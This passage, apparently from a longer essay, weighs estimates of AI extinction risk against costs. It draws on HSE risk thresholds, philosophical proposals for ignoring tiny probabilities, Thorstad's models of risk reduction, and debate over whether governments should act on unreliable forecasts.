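Suppose we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, which makes L $8.2 quadrillion. A $1 billion research programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above about 1 in 82,000. A slowdown of AI development that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 0.24%. So a person can consistently consider a 0.1% risk large enough to justify the research but too small to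 justify the slowdown.

### Expected deaths and official limits

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the world population of 8.2 billion gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over many worlds facing the same risk. A probability of 0.38% gives about 31 million expected deaths, and one in 10 million gives 820. The average is the right figure for comparing costs and benefits, even though no single world would lose 31 million people this way, since extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen.

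Regulators have had to decide which risks are too small to act on. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers industrial sites where a major accident is possible. For members of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, though the operator still has to follow up-to-date standards and good practice. Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended to other industries an approach HSE had first worked out for nuclear power stations.

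Extinction is also a risk of death for each individual, so we can place the estimates on the same scale by spreading them evenly over the years they cover:

| Estimate of extinction risk | Expected deaths | Risk to each person per year | HSE's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts in 2022) | 246 million | 1 in 2,600 | Intolerable |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters in 2022) | 31 million | 1 in 20,500 | Tolerable only if ALARP |
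| 0.1% in a century | 8.2 million | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable only if ALARP |
| 1 in 10 million in a century | 820 | 1 in a billion | Broadly acceptable |

The superforecasters' figure is about 50 times the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

The comparison overstates how well supported the AI estimates are, because engineers can often back up a figure for a chemical plant with records of how often valves and pumps fail. It also understates how bad extinction would be. If 8.2 billion people each ran an independent 1 in a million risk every year, about 8,200 would die annually and humanity would survive. With a single shared risk of 1 in a million, everyone would die together or not at all. Each person's risk is identical in both cases, but most people would consider the second much worse. HSE has separate criteria for accidents that could kill many people at once.

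### Proposals to ignore very small probabilities

Some philosophers think that probabilities below a certain size should count as zero, however much is at stake. This would let a person refuse Pascal's mugger. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects several suggested thresholds. The Comte de Buffon, an 18th-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death of a 47-year-old man and a 37-year-old one, on the grounds that nobody worries about that difference.

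The mathematician Émile Borel preferred a threshold of 1 in a million. According to *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), he also called the principle that a very improbable event will not happen "the only law of chance". That principle connects probabilities with what we observe, but it doesn't imply that a very improbable disaster deserves no precautions.

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* is the modern defence of a threshold. Monton sets his own at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as having no chance. He accepts that other people may reasonably choose a different threshold.

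The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the probabilities relevant to AI are well above any plausible threshold, at least for society as a whole. They think even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut this risk by at least 1%, which is an absolute reduction of at least 1 in 100,000. Wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive doesn't seem fanatical, even though the risk of dying on the drive is only about 1 in a million.

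Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds are both judgements, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's but above Condorcet's. The seat belt is still a good comparison, because it shows that people take precautions against risks of this size when the precautions require little effort.

Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals, estimating that a $10,000 donation would reduce the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. They also calculate that NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, which had cost $71 million by 2012, cut the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. That equals Monton's threshold, so a taxpayer who contributed $99 could ignore the benefit, even though the search as a whole reduced the risk by about 1 in 3 billion.

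In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her thesis, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though firing them all would probably have worked. She concludes that anyone who wants a threshold for ignoring small chances has to apply it to what people can do together, and that it then no longer rules out work on existential risk.

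Another problem is that a risk can fall above or below the threshold depending on the period considered. An extinction risk of 0.38% over 78 years is about 1 in 7.5 million per day, which is below the thresholds set by Buffon, Condorcet and Borel. Someone who considered each day separately could therefore ignore the whole risk. Buffon's own example has the same flaw, since a man who faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

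Pruss (2022) gives a version of this in *How to discount small probabilities*. Suppose a game pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and 19,998. Anyone would want to play, because the average prize is about $10,000. But each result has a probability of only 1 in 20,000, so a person using Buffon's threshold would ignore every one.

A possible fix, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, is to rank outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extreme ends. Near-term extinction would usually still count under this rule, because some outcomes, such as permanent mass suffering, are worse. However, people who follow the rule can be led through a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free.

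Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for a threshold. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to settle the probability of very improbable outcomes, so we sometimes have good reason to round that probability down to zero. That seems right when the choice is between probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵. But rounding a risk down requires good evidence that it is in that range, and nobody has such evidence about AI.

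### Thorstad's reply about stacked premises

Thorstad accepts that Greaves and MacAskill's reply may work when the only uncertainty is ordinary factual uncertainty. But the largest benefits that longtermists claim also depend on the time of perils hypothesis, high risk today, and disputed views about ethics and rational choice. He argues that the chance that all of these are true can easily fall below even Monton's threshold.

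It takes a lot of doubt to push a probability below the threshold. Starting from 1 in 100,000, adding five independent premises that each have a 1% chance of being true would give 10⁻¹⁵, still slightly above the threshold, and a sixth would give 10⁻¹⁷. If each premise had a 10% chance instead, it would take eleven.

Thorstad's point is fair against arguments that depend on 10⁵⁰ future people, and it is another reason to distrust repeated use of the nontrivial probability gambit. It has much less force when the aim is to protect people already alive. The argument for protecting them requires only that the danger is real and that somebody can reduce it, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 already allows for doubt about both.

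### When a higher risk doesn't make action more valuable

People naturally assume that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that this can fail. He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

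v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected to follow it, so the action is worth:

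f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving a risk of 2%. In the first case the action saves more people now, but the civilisation it saves will probably not last long. Splitting the total shows both effects:

| Gain from halving this century's risk | From 20% to 10% | From 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| In this century | 0.10v | 0.01v |
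| In later centuries | 0.40v | 0.49v |
| Total | 0.50v | 0.50v |

If the action instead removes one percentage point of risk, it is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, compared with 0.5v when it is 2%. Thorstad also tries versions in which later centuries become more valuable or the action reduces risk in every century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, removing a tenth of it in every century is worth only five-ninths of v.

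The main exception is the time of perils, to which Chappell's point about small chances of high stakes applies.

The model is a useful correction to people who cite a frightening probability of extinction as proof that preventing it is astronomically important, but it doesn't show that a high risk is unimportant. Half a century of everyone's existence is an enormous amount to gain. A government that mainly cares about its present citizens should use the table's first row, which covers the time when people now living would benefit, and the value there is ten times larger when the risk is 20%.

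### Whether governments should act on unreliable numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is partly political. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The greater a policy's burden, and the more unevenly it falls, the better the explanation the state owes the public. For example, a ban on openly releasing powerful AI models would hurt the people and companies that use them, and "a forecaster said 3%" would be a poor reason to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions.

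They also worry about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They say that, since billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit calculation assuming a risk of just 1% would imply enormous spending and perhaps a halt to AI development.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which also treats such figures as unreliable, notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, set limits on harms they can observe, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and ask for visible progress before committing more.

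The demand for public reasons has a good precedent in nuclear safety. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* also recommends involving the public alongside the technical analysis. Under both recommendations, officials would still use numbers but would be expected to explain them.

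Defenders of forecasts similarly argue that numbers make judgements clearer. "Negligible" can mean 1 in 100 to one official and 1 in a million to another, and nobody will notice the disagreement until they write the numbers down. Changes in a forecast can be informative too. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on one prediction website gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a much easier question than extinction because troops were visible on the border, but forecasts can also help officials identify which events should worry them before a catastrophe.

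Some defenders go further and say that refusing to quantify a danger amounts to giving it a weight of zero. This is often true in practice, because budgets leave out dangers that nobody has estimated. But it isn't always true, since a government can take precautions without a number, as it does for pandemics. Even then, it has to act as if the probability were within some range. On the figures at the start of this section, a government that pays for the $1 billion research programme but rejects the $10 trillion slowdown is acting as if the risk were between 1 in 82,000 and 0.24%. It might as well state that range so that people can debate it.

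Unreliable estimates also don't show that the risk is low. If nobody can tell whether it is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can rule out 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The commenter also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is a confident judgement about a risk they describe as impossible to estimate.

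### Which policies depend on the figure

The next table compares the research programme and the slowdown with a long halt to advanced AI that costs $200 trillion in lost growth and removes 90% of the risk. All the costs and effects are invented. Each entry is the cost per expected life saved, counting only people now alive.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
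| Research: $1 billion, removes 1% of the risk | $12,000 | $1,200 | $120 |
| Slowdown: $10 trillion, removes half | $2.4 million | $240,000 | $24,000 |
| Long halt: $200 trillion, removes 90% | $27 million | $2.7 million | $270,000 |

If a life is valued at $1 million, the research is worth its cost in every column, the slowdown at 1% and 10%, and the long halt only at 10%. So people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree to fund the research. They could probably also agree on outside testing of powerful models, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and better protection against theft, which cost relatively little and would also reduce smaller harms such as cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a slowdown or a halt needs a much better justification but, contrary to what they fear, a 1% risk doesn't automatically imply a halt.

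For the expensive policies, the effect on the risk can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observes that a policymaker has to know what a measure would change, and a probability of doom alone doesn't show that. Suppose the slowdown has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half, perhaps by handing the lead to less careful developers. On average it would remove a tenth of the risk, and the probability needed to justify it would rise from 0.24% to 1.2%. If the two chances were equal, the slowdown wouldn't reduce the risk on average, so no probability would justify it.

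Policies that make sense at every estimate of the risk can still be far too weak. If the risk is 10%, a programme that removes 1% of it leaves 9.9%, or about 812 million expected deaths. A government that can't settle on a figure could therefore start with the cheap measures and prepare a slowdown, naming the events that would trigger it. This helps only if those events come early enough for the government to act.
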